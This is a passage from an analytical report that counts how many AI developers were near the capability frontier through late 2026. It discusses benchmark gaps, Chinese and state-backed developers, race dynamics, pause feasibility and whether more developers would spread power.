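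With a six-month limit, the number of frontier developers doubled in 2026, but only back to its level of two years earlier. With a twelve-month limit, it grew slightly. It did not grow on the strictest test, which is holding the top score. Every model that set a record on Epoch's index between GPT-4 in March 2023 and August 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### How fragile the count is

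Tiny differences can move a company in or out of the count. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 by 0.03 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If it had scored 0.04 points higher, Anthropic's lag would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.8. Microsoft qualified in 2024 only because of Phi-4, a small research model. Its contract with OpenAI kept it from training a large one at the time. Ergo's lag will pass six months on 9 December 2026 unless Amazon releases a better model.

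Measuring the gap in months also understates how far the leaders have pulled ahead. Epoch's record score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, 11.5 points above the June record. Google was three months behind but trailed by eight points, or about seven months of progress at the old pace.

The choice of test matters even more. Several developers look close to the frontier when models are ranked by human votes. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. They would prefer Anthropic's answer to that of DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points, about 61% of the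 time.

Few developers look close to the frontier on hard private tests. On a coding test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best Anthropic model scored 51% and the best OpenAI model 34%, while Google, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta all scored between 16% and 17%. Surge AI is a vendor and the test has only 60 tasks, but Amazon's private tests of Ergo also showed a much larger gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. If the private tests are the better guide, Moonshot and Amazon would probably fall outside a six-month limit.

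The earlier dates have the same problem. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, put DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, while the rule above puts it 3.6 months behind. The 2024 count of six may therefore be too high, and a lower count would make the growth since then look larger.

### Who entered and who left

At the end of 2024, nine companies were within a year of the leader. A year later, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral had fallen more than a year behind, while Moonshot and Z.ai had joined the group. In 2026 Meta returned and Amazon entered. Microsoft may have returned too, but the evidence for its newest models comes mostly from its own comparisons. Mistral has not returned. In late November, Artificial Analysis scored Mistral's newest large model at 26, against 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

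Other developers gave up earlier or were bought. MosaicML, Salesforce, Baichuan and 01.AI all released models in 2023 but have none in Epoch's data after early 2024. The best of these models, 01.AI's Yi-34B, scored 117 when GPT-4 had 126, so the loss of these developers did not shrink the frontier group. Databricks bought MosaicML, and SpaceX bought xAI and Cursor. SpaceX's purchases left the number of frontier developers unchanged but removed Cursor as a possible separate entrant.

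Losing access probably had little to do with Meta's return or Amazon's entry. Meta began rebuilding before Google limited its access to Gemini, and Amazon had been training models for years without any supplier cutting it off. Thinking Machines scored 31 in November, about level with Z.ai, but former OpenAI staff founded it to build models, so it was never a large customer that became a developer because of a restriction. Moonshot and Z.ai are harder to judge.

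### Chinese developers

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had since cut the gap from a disputed 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all released models in 2023, and by June 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was within a point of the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, and Anthropic later stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. China is the clearest example of strong rivals growing up where American suppliers refuse to sell, but although the refusals sent these companies customers, they could not have been why the companies started building models. Beijing's own approval rules for public chatbots would have kept American companies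 out of much of the market anyway.

Chip limits have the opposite effect. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures count chips by location, so they leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot cut its lag at release from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 days with K3.1 Pro, mainly by post-training the same base model for longer, which takes far fewer chips than pretraining. A chip shortage is therefore likely to delay Moonshot's next pretrained model, and each day of delay would add a day to its lag.

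### State-backed models

Governments have the strongest reason to react to the June 2026 directive, since it cut off foreigners by nationality. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted that countries worried about losing American models would probably turn to Chinese ones, which would not increase the number of frontier developers. Leicht doubted that middle powers could build frontier systems today but wanted them to keep some ability to build in case their access deals failed.

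The best-known public programmes predate the directive. In February 2025, the European Commission announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very large models. That August, South Korea chose five teams to develop national models. The directive may still have strengthened the case for such spending.

Publicly funded models so far support Leicht's doubt. K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university, scored 18 on the November list, compared with 46 for Kimi. An earlier Abu Dhabi model, Falcon-180B, scored 112 on Epoch's index in September 2023, when GPT-4 had 126. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A government that wants a model anyone can inspect may be satisfied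 with one like this, even if it is far from the frontier.

The December 2026 count comes too early to measure any new effort the directive provoked. Meta, which already had the staff and chips, took nine months to rebuild its systems. Microsoft took about eleven months from announcing its superintelligence team to finish pretraining MAI-Base-2. A government or company that started from scratch in June 2026 could hardly have a competitive model before the second half of 2027.

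### Whether more developers would speed up the race

Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that a careful developer will gain a long lead and spend part of it on safety work, which is harder with more rivals close behind. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

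The table of counts also roughly shows how many companies a pause would have to include. A company six months behind that keeps up its speed will reach today's frontier about six months after the leaders stop. In December 2026, a six-month pause would need six companies, and a twelve-month pause at least ten, four of them Chinese. At the end of 2025, the numbers were three and eight. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them would keep it is 73% with three companies, 53% with six and 35% with ten.

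Those percentages probably overstate the problem. Five of the six companies are American, and the US government could bind all five with one rule, so the number of governments involved may matter more than the number of companies. Followers would also slow down once the leaders stopped releasing models for them to copy and distil.

There is little evidence so far that having more developers has sped up AI progress. Epoch's record score rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, although the six-month count of developers fell from six to three during 2025. Epoch found that the rate had been only six points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that this new method mattered more than the number of competitors. Progress was faster in the autumn of 2026, but METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with research.

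Leads at the frontier have become shorter. GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Newcomers did not cause this, because only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the lead from one another. If Anthropic paused alone in December 2026, OpenAI could overtake it within weeks, however many companies were behind them. A newcomer further back would matter only if the pause were long or jointly agreed.

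### Whether more developers would spread power

The Stimson Center's article argued that restrictions concentrate control over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and that governments can use safety measures to discipline companies they dislike. It recommended instead making society harder to attack, for instance by fixing software flaws faster, and keeping models open so that outsiders can inspect and adapt them. It predicted that an openly available model would be as capable as Anthropic's Mythos within a year. On general ability, this took about four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, scored above Fable 5, which has the same trained parameters as Mythos 5.

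Open-weight models are further behind in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Supporters of restriction can cite the attacks, while the Stimson Center's side can cite the slow delivery of the fixes.

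The test is more relevant to open weights than to the number of developers. A new company that kept its model closed would give customers another supplier without giving attackers a copy that nobody can withdraw. An existing developer that publishes its weights spreads the model's dangers, even though the number of developers stays the same.

New developers also protect customers only if they are independent of whoever might cut those customers off. Amazon and Meta give an American firm two more places to go if Anthropic refuses to serve it. They protect a European or Indian firm much less against another US government order, which could cover all five American companies at once. Amazon's published weights help somewhat, but the government could still stop Amazon from publishing the next version. One strong developer outside the United States would help foreign customers more than several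 new ones inside it. Moonshot is the only non-American developer within six months of the frontier, and using its models means depending on a company that answers to the Chinese government.
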